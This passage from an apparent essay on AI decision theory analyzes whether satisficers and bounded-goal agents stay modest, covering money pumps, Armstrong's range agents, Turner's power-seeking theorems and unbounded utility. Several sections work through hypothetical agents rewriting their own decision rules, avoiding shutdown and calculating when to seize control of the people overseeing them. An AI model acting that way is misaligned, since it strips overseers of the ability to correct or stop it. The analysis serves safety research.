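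As one reader noted, the planning satisficer still has more freedom than a maximizer, because it can use its old tie-breaking rule whenever several plans meet its threshold. For example, if losing the toss were worth 9 instead of 8, taking the first prize would be worth 9 and holding out would be worth 9.5. The satisficer could follow either plan, but a maximizer would have to hold out.

### Which axiom Sally breaks

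No utility function can account for all of Sally's choices. After winning, she treats 9 and 10 as equally acceptable. Before the toss, she accepts an even chance of 10 or 8 and rejects an even chance of 9 or 8. If 9 and 10 had the same utility, these two gambles would have the same expected utility.

She violates the independence axiom. Suppose she prefers every acceptable prospect to every unacceptable one and is otherwise indifferent. Then she prefers 9 paperclips to 8. By independence, she should also prefer an even chance of 9 or 8 to 8 for certain. But both options have expected values below her threshold, 8.5 and 8, so she is indifferent between them. Her preferences satisfy the other three axioms. Continuity holds trivially because, with only two levels of preference, no prospect falls strictly between two others.

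Coherence arguments therefore apply to Sally, and we can construct a case in which she loses paperclips. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson, 2020) analyzes a decision problem with the same structure as the game show and describes a money pump based on it, which is easy to adapt to paperclips. Suppose the final prize is 12 instead of 10, and before the toss the host offers to sell Sally a lock that will force her to turn down the 9. She gets the lock for one paperclip, which she gives up however the coin lands. Without the lock, Sally expects to take the 9, so her prospects are worth 8.5, which is unacceptable to her. With it, she gets either 7 or 11, an average of 9, so she buys it. If she had simply turned down the 9 without the lock, she would have had 8 or 12, one more paperclip in either case.

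The strength of the charge of irrationality depends on what Sally prefers after winning. If she strictly prefers to stop at 9, Gustafsson needs only two premises. The first is that a rational agent doesn't follow a plan when it prefers another plan that it could follow. The second is that rational preferences never force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality. If she is merely indifferent between 9 and 12, however, nothing forces her to take the 9, and the argument needs notably stronger premises. One is that a strict preference always survives some small worsening of every outcome in the preferred prospect. Sally could reject that premise because she has only two levels of preference, so an outcome that is already unacceptable can't become any worse for her. She would still have lost a paperclip by her own utility function.

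An agent can also violate independence without being open to this kind of loss. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay that argues for dropping the axiom, discusses a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. He showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always follows through on its plans and always chooses by looking only at what is still possible. An agent can give up the second condition by making what Edward McClennen calls resolute choices, which means picking the best plan for the whole problem and keeping to it, even if it would choose differently by considering only the options left halfway through. If Sally chose this way, she would turn down the 9 without needing a lock.

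The essay makes the same claim about "sophisticated" choosers, who predict their later choices and plan around them, but this seems too strong. Sally pays for the lock because she correctly predicts that she would take the 9.

### The same game with a capped goal

Suppose instead that Sally maximizes the expected value of min(*n*, 9). Taking the first prize is worth 8.5, as before. Holding out is now worth

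½ × 8 + ½ × min(10, 9) = 8.5.

The two plans are equally good, so she has no motive to become an agent that would hold out. This would still be true if the final prize were 12 or a million. She wouldn't buy the lock either, since it would reduce her expected utility to ½ × 7 + ½ × 9 = 8. Her preferences also satisfy independence, because 9 and 10 are equally good to her and remain so when each is combined with an even chance of 8.

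In this version Sally has a capped goal and no threshold. If she has both, she may still have a reason to rewrite herself. Suppose her utility is min(*n*, 9), her threshold is 8, and every prize is one paperclip smaller, so she gets 7 if she loses and can choose between 8 now and 9 later if she wins. Her expected utility is 7.5 if she stays a satisficer and 8 if she becomes a maximizer. She therefore rewrites herself, but as a maximizer of min(*n*, 9), she gains nothing from a tenth paperclip.

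| Case | Goal content before | Decision rule before | Goal content after | Decision rule after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally in the original game | *n* | accept 9 or more in expectation | *n* | maximize |
| Sally with a capped goal and a threshold | min(*n*, 9) | accept 8 or more in expectation | min(*n*, 9) | maximize |
| Goal-content drift | min(*n*, 9) | maximize | *n* | maximize |

Sally in the original game and the agent whose goal drifts both end up maximizing *n*, and from then on their behavior is the same. But Sally's utility function was linear all along, so her goal was never limited and only her decision rule changed.

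An observer who meets her before the rewrite can discover this by offering her a choice between six paperclips for certain and a coin toss that yields eighteen or nothing. She will take the toss, because its expected value of nine meets her threshold and six doesn't. A maximizer of min(*n*, 9) would take the six, because it values the toss at ½ × 9 = 4.5. An agent that takes the toss must care about paperclips beyond the ninth.

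The two cases also need different remedies. Protecting the utility function against edits wouldn't stop Sally, since she doesn't edit it. Her designers would have to protect the threshold rule or give her a goal that is itself limited. Protecting the rule looks hard. A participant in the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* said it was very tricky to write a ban on becoming or unleashing "a maximiser or something similar". Another thought that making a satisficer safe was probably as hard as writing a safe utility function.

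### Was the satisficer badly specified?

The commenter who wanted a satisficer's contentment to be part of its utility function also objected that Armstrong's description of the agent already assumed his result. The commenter argued that an agent will treat anything outside its utility function as an unnecessary imposition and ignore it if it can. The commenter compared Armstrong's satisficer to an honest man modeled as someone who wants as much money as possible and is bound by the law, but can exempt himself from it whenever he wants.

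Armstrong replied that satisficing is a way of making decisions in which an agent is content with an outcome even though it might prefer a better one. He said that the commenter's agent, whose utility stops rising, was just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. He thought the remaining dispute was only about words, because satisficers in his sense tend to become maximizers and those in the commenter's sense already are. The commenter agreed.

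The choice of words matters when judging an agent because the two designs have different goals. If Armstrong's satisficer becomes a maximizer, it will pursue paperclips without limit, while the commenter's agent is a maximizer that gains nothing from a tenth paperclip. The objection is a good reason to put the limit in the goal, but it doesn't show that Armstrong's agent is impossible or even unusual. An engineer could build one by giving a planning program an open-ended score and having it stop at the first plan that scores at least nine.

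Readers also discussed ways to make a threshold last, such as requiring that the agent's expected utility never fall below it again. But the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because its expected utility can't fall if it receives no new information.

Another reader hoped that several thresholds would be safer than one, since maximizing one quantity might use up resources needed for another. The reply was that an agent with thresholds *N*₁ and *N*₂ for utilities *U*₁ and *U*₂ could combine them into min(*U*₁ − *N*₁, *U*₂ − *N*₂) and require an expected value above zero. This is stricter than requiring each utility to exceed its threshold on average. Suppose a coin toss will put one of the two utilities 3 above its threshold and the other 1 below. Each is 1 above on average, but the smaller margin is always −1. But if a maximizer of the combined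 function could get its expected value above zero, both utilities would exceed their thresholds on average, and the agent would have no objection to becoming that maximizer.

In the game show, Sally can't approve of staying as she is, so a satisficer can fail to be reflectively consistent, whereas Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Arbital also points out that blocking complete rewrites isn't enough, because maximizing can enter at any of the many reasoning steps where taking the highest-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random good one. A satisficer would reliably stay mild only if all its steps ran on fixed, known algorithms that don't maximize, and if anything it built to do its computing elsewhere were no more complicated than a pocket calculator.

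### Aiming at a range of expected utility

A threshold satisficer can become a maximizer because no amount of expected utility is too much for it. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong (2017) considers agents for which too much expected utility is as bad as too little. They maximize *f*(E(*U*)), where *f* is non-monotonic. For example, *f* might be 1 when expected utility is between 4 and 6, and 0 otherwise.

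A threshold satisficer fits the same formula if *f* is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. Because *f* never decreases as expected utility rises, a plan with higher expected utility always scores at least as well, so the satisficer can accept whatever a maximizer would choose. An agent with a range from 4 to 6 may have to reject the maximizer's plan because it overshoots the range.

In Armstrong's example, three actions have utilities 0, 5 and 10. One is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. A maximizer would average (5 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 8.3, which is above the range. Of the eight plans that specify one choice for each possible pair, only two fall within the range, both with an average of 5. Both are circular. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, and the other makes the opposite choice each time. Choosing at random from each pair also averages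 5.

An agent like this has no reason to become a maximizer of *U* as long as maximizing would take it above the range. If the highest expected utility it could reach were 5.5, which is within the range, it would accept becoming one. It might also accept becoming a maximizer of a different function, such as one that peaks at 5.

Not becoming a maximizer of *U* is a weaker property than reflective stability, and the agent may still change itself into something else. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, it doesn't need to, because it can wait to see which action disappears, take the 5 if possible, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. But with utilities of 0, 4 and 11, waiting might leave it with only 0 and 4, and no choice between those gets its expected utility above 4. Before it knows which action will disappear, a circular plan would still average 5, so the agent has a reason to bind itself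 to that plan in advance. In the comments, Armstrong called the design "highly unstable" and said that it would usually turn itself into something else very fast.

It doesn't make the agent mild either. Suppose a paperclip agent wants the expected number of paperclips to be between 8 and 9.5. It could bend some wire at a bench. It could also seize every factory within reach, make itself practically certain of producing ten paperclips, and then let a random device cancel production with probability 0.1. The expected number would be about 9, so both plans meet the goal. Armstrong acknowledges that the design doesn't exclude a random mixture of an extreme policy and an inefficient one. A commenter suggested setting a range for the variance as well. That might exclude the random device, but the agent could still seize the factories and make exactly nine paperclips.

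Another commenter asked what would stop the agent from gathering resources so that its chance of staying within the range rises from 99.9 to 99.999 percent. Armstrong answered that the agent could do this but wouldn't have to. If the range is 0.8 to 1, a plan with a 90 percent chance of utility 1 and a 10 percent chance of 0 has an expected utility of 0.9, which is already in the range. Doubts about the agent's sensors might reduce the 90 percent to 89, which is still enough. A bounded maximizer would gain a little from removing those doubts, an incentive the range agent doesn't have. Armstrong still concluded that the range agent "isn't really any better" than a satisficer, because both can choose the extreme plan.

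An agent that aims at its own expectations can also benefit from ignorance. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants its confidence in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and could settle the question by watching a videotape. If its confidence is already in that range, its best move is not to watch the tape.

Later work has turned the idea into algorithms. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* quotes Armstrong's 2011 argument and has its agents aim for a particular expected total instead of a minimum. The method showed promise on simple repeated choices between options with noisy payoffs, but fell short in more complex environments. Part of the difficulty is that an agent aiming for a particular total may need accurate estimates of how much each action will yield, while a maximizer needs only to learn which action is best.

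The agent in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) instead plans with a known model of the environment. It keeps the expected totals of several measures within a chosen set, such as ten apples or oranges at no more than a euro each. At each step it sets new targets for the situations that might come next, so that the average still falls within the original set.

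This would solve Sally's problem. Suppose the agent aims for exactly 9 in the game with a final prize of 12. Losing gives it 8, so its target after winning has to be 10. It can reach that target without a lock or a rewrite by holding out for the 12 with probability 1/3 and taking the 9 otherwise, since ⅓ × 12 + ⅔ × 9 = 10. Dima and colleagues note that an agent that starts as a threshold satisficer can even move further from maximizing under their algorithm, because its target range may lose its top end. Their guarantee covers finite environments in which the agent never returns to an earlier state, and it assumes that the agent keeps running the algorithm.

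The target set alone doesn't keep the agent's actions modest. Many policies can usually meet the same target, so Dima and colleagues add separate safety criteria for choosing among them. One estimates how unpredictable the agent could make its environment from a given state, whether through a fault or on purpose, so that the agent can avoid such states. Another measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, perhaps one learned by observing people at similar tasks. Criteria like these would give a paperclip agent a reason to stay at the bench. (Quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few percent of a baseline distribution of actions, are also meant to provide this kind of restraint.) Dima and colleagues recommend that the agent choose partly at random, with safer actions more likely, rather than simply minimize any of the safety measures. They argue that a random choice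 among adequate actions is very unlikely to be "special in a harmful way".

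## Checking whether an unchanged bounded goal leads to extreme action

An agent that keeps a satiable goal can still take extreme action if it maximizes expected utility. The standard example comes from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* turns the story into a test case by giving the broomstick a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. This goal looks limited because it concerns one cauldron, ends at a fixed time, can be met with a few buckets of water, and has a maximum utility of 1.

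### The cauldron, the pink car and the paperclip inspector

The broomstick fills the cauldron and checks the water level but, like the paperclip agent with its cameras, it can't be completely sure it has succeeded. Under Cromwell's rule, a principle of Bayesian reasoning, an agent should never give a claim about the world a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because no later evidence could change that probability. So the broomstick's probability that the cauldron is full stays below 1. Its expected utility equals that probability, and adding another bucket of water raises it slightly. According to Arbital, there can therefore be an endless series of policies, each slightly better than the one before and each requiring more effort.

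Suppose the broomstick is 99 percent sure the cauldron is full, and each further bucket halves the remaining chance of failure. The first extra bucket adds 0.005 to its expected utility, the tenth adds about 0.00001, and the twentieth about 0.00000001. All the extra buckets together add at most 0.01. The broomstick still prefers pouring another bucket to stopping, because stopping adds nothing.

The same thing happens with an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Arbital points out that this agent prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it very slightly more likely that at least one car is pink, that plan has the highest expected utility. Arbital also gives a sufficient condition for an agent to use up all the energy in the universe: whatever prospect it has secured, it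 prefers, however slightly, another that takes one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule) to achieve.

Bostrom's AI, which keeps checking that it has made its paperclips, is a slightly different case, because counting paperclips doesn't produce any. Suppose the agent is 99 percent sure that it has made ten good paperclips and could carry out a perfect inspection. If it has no wire left, the inspection is worth nothing to it. There is a 99 percent chance that the probability of success will rise to 1 and a 1 percent chance that it will fall to 0, which averages out at the 0.99 it started with. If the agent has spare wire, and repairs work 99 percent of the time, its chance of success with an inspection is

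0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999.

So checking is valuable only to an agent that can fix the problems it finds. An agent that intends to go on checking needs to keep wire, tools and power in reserve, which gives it a reason to protect them. It will also need new kinds of check. Counting again with the same camera soon becomes useless, since a second count can't reveal a fault that affected both counts. Once the easy checks are done, the agent needs better instruments to resolve the remaining doubts.

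### What the argument needs

An agent with a bounded goal will keep going in this way if it meets four conditions.

1. It maximizes expected utility, so it acts on even the smallest gain.
2. Nothing else in its utility function outweighs the gain.
3. Whatever it has already done, some further action open to it would remove part of the remaining risk.
4. That action doesn't endanger success by as much as it helps.

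An agent that meets all four conditions stops only when it runs out of time or resources. Whether a coherent agent must meet them is a separate question.

Arbital suggests that the agent accept any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95 instead of maximizing. Like the paperclip thresholds, this threshold lets the broomstick stop but doesn't keep its plan modest. It could still flood the workshop, or destroy the world after 1 pm. Arbital adds that designers would also have to check the agent's subprocesses. A broomstick with a modest threshold might contain a routine that maximizes memory efficiency, and that routine could use resources without limit.

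*A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post about Bostrom's example, points out that a machine told to achieve its goal with probability *p* may never be certain that it has reached *p*, and so may keep checking. Whether this happens depends on where the designer puts the threshold. If the agent's goal is "have a 95 percent chance of success" and it maximizes the probability of meeting that goal, it still has a reason to keep checking, now to make sure that its chance of success is really 95 percent. If the threshold is in the decision rule instead, the agent stops once its estimated chance of success reaches 0.95, even if it isn't certain that the estimate is right.

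Penalties and competing aims can also stop an agent if its utility function includes them. If each extra bucket lowers the broomstick's utility by 0.000001, it pours thirteen and stops, because the fourteenth would add only about 0.0000006. Concern for other people can work the same way. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A small goal makes such restraint easier to achieve. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent that already has a 0.999 chance of success can gain at most 0.001, so it will reject any plan whose harm lowers its utility by more than that. An agent that values every paperclip equally might need a penalty as large as 10^20 paperclips.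 In either case, the penalty has to cover the right harm. A penalty per bucket doesn't discourage a plan that uses one bucket and a stolen power station. A maximizer may also take strange measures to reduce the penalty itself, as Arbital warns about agents that try to drive their side effects down to zero.

Cromwell's rule implies that the probability of success is below 1, which leaves room for improvement, but the agent may have no means of improving it. If the broomstick's only remaining doubt is that it might be hallucinating the whole workshop, another bucket wouldn't help much, because it would probably be part of the same hallucination. An agent with one bucket and ten minutes until 1 pm will run out of useful actions fairly soon, but one that can design instruments, hire people and build factories may take much longer.

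Real agents also estimate probabilities imprecisely. The standard number format on most computers can't distinguish 1 from a number that falls short of it by much less than 10^-16. A broomstick that stored its chance of success in this format would calculate no gain from adding buckets after about the fiftieth. Errors in its model of the workshop would probably outweigh such small gains long before then. This imprecision weakens the assumption that a real system will act on arbitrarily small improvements, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. An agent that can't tell which of two plans is better may still choose the extreme one, and a better-designed agent could instead store its chance of failure, which the same format can represent even when it is far smaller than 10^-16.

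The last condition fails when the extra effort creates new risks. Enough water might crack the cauldron. A flood also attracts attention, and in the film Mickey tries to destroy the broomstick. If the broomstick expects Mickey to empty the cauldron in anger, it has a reason to stop pouring before he notices. More drastic actions are more likely to be opposed, so the argument needs a separate calculation for agents that are considering taking power from people.

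### Risky seizures of power

Suppose an agent can follow an ordinary plan that produces one good paperclip with probability 0.999. It could instead try to take control of everything that might interfere with its work, including the people in charge of it. If the seizure works, which has probability *s*, the agent's chance of having a paperclip at the end of the day rises to 0.999999. If it fails, people shut the agent down and there is no paperclip.

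An agent whose utility is 1 if there is at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise will try only if

*s* × 0.999999 > 0.999,

which means that *s* must be above about 0.999001. Even a seizure with a 99.9 percent chance of working isn't good enough. The agent would be risking a nearly certain success to remove a small remaining doubt.

Now suppose the agent's utility is *n*, the number of paperclips, and a successful seizure would let it make 10^20 of them. The ordinary plan has an expected utility of 0.999 and the seizure has one of about *s* × 10^20, so the agent will attempt the seizure whenever *s* is above about 10^-20. It will accept almost any chance of success because success would yield far more paperclips than the ordinary plan.

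The function *n*/(*n*+1) gives a result between these two. One paperclip is worth 1/2, so the ordinary plan is worth 0.4995, while 10^20 paperclips are worth almost 1. An agent with this goal attempts the seizure if the chance of success is at least roughly even. Its utility is bounded, but its goal is open-ended, so it still has a lot to gain from power. The first agent is much more cautious because the ordinary plan already gives it nearly the maximum utility.

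That caution depends on the task being easy. In general, if the ordinary plan succeeds with probability *p*, a successful seizure raises this to *q*, and a failed seizure leaves no chance of success, then the agent with the satiable goal tries when

*s* > *p*/*q*.

Suppose the task is to find a cure for a disease by Friday, and the ordinary plan has a 20 percent chance of success. If controlling every laboratory in the world would make success almost certain, the agent will try to take control whenever its chance of doing so is more than about 20 percent. The goal is as satiable as the paperclip goal, since one cure satisfies it completely. A designer who relies on limited goals therefore needs to choose goals that the agent can probably achieve by modest means.

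The agent's caution also depends on failure being costly. Suppose the agent makes its paperclip first and then considers a seizure, and the people who would stop it would probably leave the paperclip alone. If the paperclip would survive a failed attempt with probability 0.99, the agent tries when

*s* > (0.999 − 0.99)/(0.999999 − 0.99),

which is about 0.9. If a failed attempt wouldn't affect the paperclip at all, the agent would try at any odds, however poor. Being shut down is a serious loss to an agent that still has work to do, but it may matter very little to one that has finished.

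An easy satiable goal protects against weak agents as long as a failed seizure would put the goal at risk. An agent about as capable as the people watching it won't have a 99.9 percent chance of overpowering them, so with a satiable goal it stays at the bench. With the goal *n*, it might make a hopeless attempt and do a lot of damage before anyone stopped it.

An overwhelmingly powerful agent passes the threshold. If its seizure would work with probability 0.9999999, trying raises its chance of having a paperclip from 0.999 to about 0.999999, and nothing in its goal rules this out. Greater ability would also make the ordinary plan more reliable, so the outcome depends on which plan's reliability improves faster. But it would be unwise to count on the ordinary plan always staying more reliable, particularly if the main remaining risk to the paperclip is human interference.

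These calculations concern a single large gamble. An agent can also reach an extreme through steps with almost no risk, such as buying spare wire, renting storage for backups, or building a helper with an unlimited goal. If a step adds 0.00001 to the chance of success and creates a 0.000001 chance of ruining it, a bounded maximizer takes the step and looks for the next one. Weak agents can do this too, but they are more likely to waste resources, such as by spending a whole budget on fifty cameras, than to attempt a takeover.

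### Turner's results on satisficers

A threshold satisficer may choose an extreme plan even though it doesn't need one, and theorems by the AI researcher Alexander Turner suggest this is more than a remote possibility. In 2021 Turner and four colleagues studied simple environments in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward for each one. They proved that most ways of assigning the rewards, in a certain sense of "most", make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many agents that don't optimize, including satisficers.

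"Power" in these theorems means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A simplified version of Pac-Man illustrates the reasoning. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and we can ask what the agent would do under each.

Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that picks at random, with equal probability, from all the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, two of the three outcomes are acceptable. If death has utility 0, which is true of two of the six assignments, both fruits are acceptable and Pac-Man always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit are acceptable, so he has an even chance of surviving. (A caption in the paper puts the share of assignments that strictly favor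 survival at two-thirds for every kind of agent shown, but its own figures for the satisficer give one-third, with the rest tied.)

The same definition gives different counts for other thresholds:

| Threshold | Acceptable outcomes | Assignments where survival is likelier | Assignments where death is likelier | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | the best one | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | the best two | 2 | 0 | 4 |
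| 0 | all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 6, the satisficer behaves like a maximizer. If the threshold is 0, it accepts any outcome, and because two of the three outcomes involve survival, it survives two times out of three whatever its utilities are. So a low threshold doesn't make this kind of agent favor modest plans. If one of a paperclip agent's acceptable plans uses the bench and ninety-nine use factories, it will choose a factory 99 percent of the time.

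The general proof swaps utilities. If an assignment makes death more likely than survival, exchanging the utilities of death and the cherry produces an assignment under which the cherry is as likely as death was, and exchanging death with the apple does the same for the apple. Each assignment that favors death therefore has two counterparts that favor survival, and different assignments never share a counterpart. In general, if the options that require power contain *n* copies of the options that don't, at least *n* times as many assignments favor the first group as favor the second, ignoring ties. Turner and Tadepalli call an agent "retargetable" if changing its utilities, or some other setting, can redirect its choices in this way.

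The proof covers any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. It doesn't cover a satisficer that breaks ties by choosing the plan that uses the fewest resources, because that rule also depends on resource use. It also doesn't cover a quantilizer whose baseline favors ordinary human actions, because the proof for quantilizers assumes a baseline in which every option is equally likely. The theorem also requires that exchanging outcomes can match the smaller group of options with parts of the larger one while leaving the full set of options unchanged, so a larger number of options isn't enough on its own.

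The theorem's main limitation for judging a particular agent is that it counts rearrangements of utilities. If we know that an agent's utility is 1 for at least nine paperclips and 0 otherwise, knowing that most rearrangements of that function would favor survival doesn't help. We need to look at which plans the agent finds acceptable and how it chooses among them. The theorem also doesn't show goal-content drift, because each agent in the comparison keeps the utilities it starts with.

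Thorstad makes a similar criticism of the 2021 theorem, and expects many of his objections to apply to its extensions. He considers someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a person who prefers robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list allows many more rearrangements that favor a crime. These rearrangements don't make it likely that the person could easily have turned out to be a criminal. Thorstad argues that an AI system that has learned its values from reasonably good training likewise didn't avoid the rearranged ones just by luck.

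Turner and Tadepalli have a partial answer, because their version of the theorem can also apply to training. They discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are hard to find by trial and error. An older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so rewarding items elsewhere can't make it fetch them. An algorithm that explores better can learn to collect whichever items the designers reward, including the many outside the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to redirect, and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. This gives the rearrangements a practical meaning, as different rewards that designers might have chosen. But it doesn't show how likely designers are to choose each one, so Thorstad's objection isn't fully answered. Turner and Tadepalli also say that their results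 don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

An agent that keeps its options open also won't necessarily take power from people. The 2021 paper conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but its theorems don't establish this. Thorstad points out that an agent whose goal is to benefit humanity or save the whales could also want to be in a good position to achieve it. He also cites Gallow's argument that getting rid of people might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow adds that an agent that tends to keep its options open doesn't necessarily tend to make them as secure as possible. The cauldron argument depends on the second tendency, which a satisficer doesn't have.

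Thorstad also objects to predicting what agents will do by counting the states available to them. Suppose the single state of being shut down is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, each representing something harmless such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most assignments of rewards favor going there. If agents would in fact go, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If capable agents would instead notice that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then the number of states does little to predict their behavior, and the argument that shutdown is unattractive to agents relies on that number.

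The second reply doesn't apply to the satisficer that Turner and Tadepalli define, because that satisficer does choose at random from a list. If a programmer entered the bench plan a thousand times, with the wire bent at slightly different angles, the agent would nearly always stay at the bench. How dangerous the satisficer is depends on how it comes up with plans and which ones it counts as different. A planner that searches widely may well find more ways to make nine paperclips with a factory than without one, since more equipment allows more methods. If it does, and it has no rule for preferring modest plans, it would probably choose a factory.

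## Checking whether coherence arguments favor unbounded goals

Coherence arguments are meant to apply to an agent whatever it values, but they don't show that limited goals are irrational, so they give an agent that is making its preferences coherent no reason to discard such goals. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow both bounded and unbounded utility functions, and stronger axioms that also cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes count against unbounded ones.

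### What the finite theorem leaves open

Take any utility function over numbers of paperclips, and suppose an agent ranks gambles by expected utility. As long as each gamble has finitely many outcomes, the agent satisfies all four axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because expected utilities are ordinary numbers, which always fall into an order. Independence holds because mixing A and B with the same chance of C adds the same amount to both. For continuity, suppose A, B and C have expected utilities *a* > *b* > *c*. The agent prefers a gamble between A and C to a sure B when the chance of A is above

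(*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*),

and prefers B when the chance is below that. The fraction always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the axiom is satisfied.

Suppose an agent can keep nine paperclips or give them up for a chance at 10^20, with none if it loses. An agent with the unbounded goal of maximizing *n*, the number of paperclips, gambles whenever the chance of winning exceeds 9 × 10^-20. An agent with the bounded goal of maximizing *n*/(*n*+1) gambles only if the chance exceeds a threshold slightly above 0.9, and no larger prize would bring that threshold below 0.9. Continuity permits both agents' preferences, because it requires only that some chance be high enough for the agent to gamble and another be low enough for it to refuse.

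So no axiom requires an agent to exchange min(*n*, 9) for *n*, and nobody can use finite gambles to build a money pump against the capped agent. The satisficer on the game show did violate independence, but only because of the threshold in her decision rule, not because of her goal. Coherence arguments give even an incoherent agent little guidance about whether to cap its goal. Suppose an agent prefers ten paperclips to nine, nine to eight, and eight to ten. It could stop its losses either by ranking ten above nine and nine above eight, or by treating nine and ten as equally good and both as better than eight.

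### A ticket that is better than any prize

The VNM theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, a forum post, constructs agents that satisfy all four axioms but don't value infinite gambles at their expected utility. For example, such an agent could be indifferent among all outcomes yet prefer a particular infinite gamble to any of them. Requiring rational agents to maximize expected utility over infinite gambles too would exclude these agents. An agent can meet that requirement only if its utility function is bounded.

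The reason is the St. Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The first heads comes on toss *k* with probability 2^-*k*, and the ticket holder then wins a prize with utility 2^*k*. For an agent whose utility is *n*, the number of paperclips, the prizes are 2, 4, 8, 16 paperclips and so on. Each possible value of *k* adds 2^-*k* × 2^*k* = 1 to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit.

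The ticket is worth more than any prize it can win, even though every prize is finite. Suppose the game stopped after 17 tosses and paid nothing if all of them came up tails. A ticket for this shorter game would be worth 17. The full game never pays less and sometimes pays more, so its ticket is worth more than 17, and therefore more than a prize of 16. The same argument, with a long enough version of the shorter game, shows that the ticket is worth more than any prize and any fee combined. An agent that has just won 16 paperclips, or 2^40, will therefore always pay a fee to exchange its winnings for a new ticket.

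*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) turns this into a guaranteed loss. In a paperclip version of the story, the agent holds ticket A. A stranger offers to swap it for ticket B, which depends on a different coin, and to add 100 paperclips. To make the swap, the agent must take a trip that uses up 50 paperclips. The two tickets are equally good, so it goes. On arrival it learns that B has won 16 paperclips. Ticket A, whose coin hasn't been tossed yet, is worth more than 116, so the agent keeps it and has lost 50 paperclips on the trip. It would have done the same whatever B had won.

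An agent that predicts its own choices won't make this trip, but it can lose paperclips unnecessarily in another way. Suppose the stranger will visit, reveal what A has won, and offer B in exchange for A and 100 paperclips. The agent can give up 50 paperclips to prevent the visit. It knows that it would accept the exchange after hearing any result and end up with B minus 100. Before the visit, it prefers A minus 50 to B minus 100, so it gives up the 50. It could have listened, declined the exchange, and kept both A and the 50 paperclips.

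A capped agent values the same ticket at

E[min(*n*, 9)] = 1 + 1 + 1 + ⅛ × 9 = 4.125,

because the chance of a prize above 8 is ⅛. It keeps any prize of 8 or more. Some results are better than a new ticket and some are worse, so no one can count on it to trade after every result.

Making utility grow more slowly doesn't help if it is still unbounded. If the agent's utility is the base-2 logarithm of *n* + 1, a prize of 2^(2^*k*) − 1 paperclips has utility 2^*k*, and the problem returns. The mathematician Karl Menger used games with such fast-growing prizes to argue that utility must be bounded. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) rejects his argument, saying that logarithmic utility also stops a gambler from risking bankruptcy, so the gambler won't pay an arbitrarily high price for a ticket. But a gambler who already holds a ticket still prefers it to each of its prizes.

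*Trust in Bayes* sets out an older argument by the philosopher Vann McGee, in which an agent with unbounded utility accepts a sequence of bets one by one and is guaranteed to lose overall. Critics replied that such puzzles can involve infinitely many strategies, each worse than some other, so an agent can hardly be blamed for choosing one that another beats. Russell and Isaacs point out that this reply doesn't cover their traveler, who could have chosen a strategy that no other beats, which was to stay at home.

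Russell and Isaacs trace the losses to a principle they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose the agent is about to learn the answer to a question that has finitely or countably many possible answers. If it would find B at least as good as A after every answer, and better after some, it should prefer B now. The agent with two tickets would prefer B after any news about A, and A after any news about B, so the principle requires it to prefer each to the other now, which is impossible. The usual argument for the finite version of the principle is that an agent shouldn't adopt a worse strategy just because it will learn something. They argue that this applies equally well when the list of answers is infinite, and such lists are common. Before looking out of a window, for example, nobody has a finite list of everything that might be outside. Someone who rejects money pumps altogether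 can reject this one too, but then the finite axioms also lose their main support.

### Savage's axioms and Fishburn's proof

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published axioms under which an agent's preferences over acts determine both its probabilities and its utilities. An act assigns an outcome to every state of the world and may have infinitely many outcomes. According to Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Savage hadn't foreseen that his axioms force utility to be bounded. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a proof in 1970, and Savage added the result to the second edition of his book in 1972.

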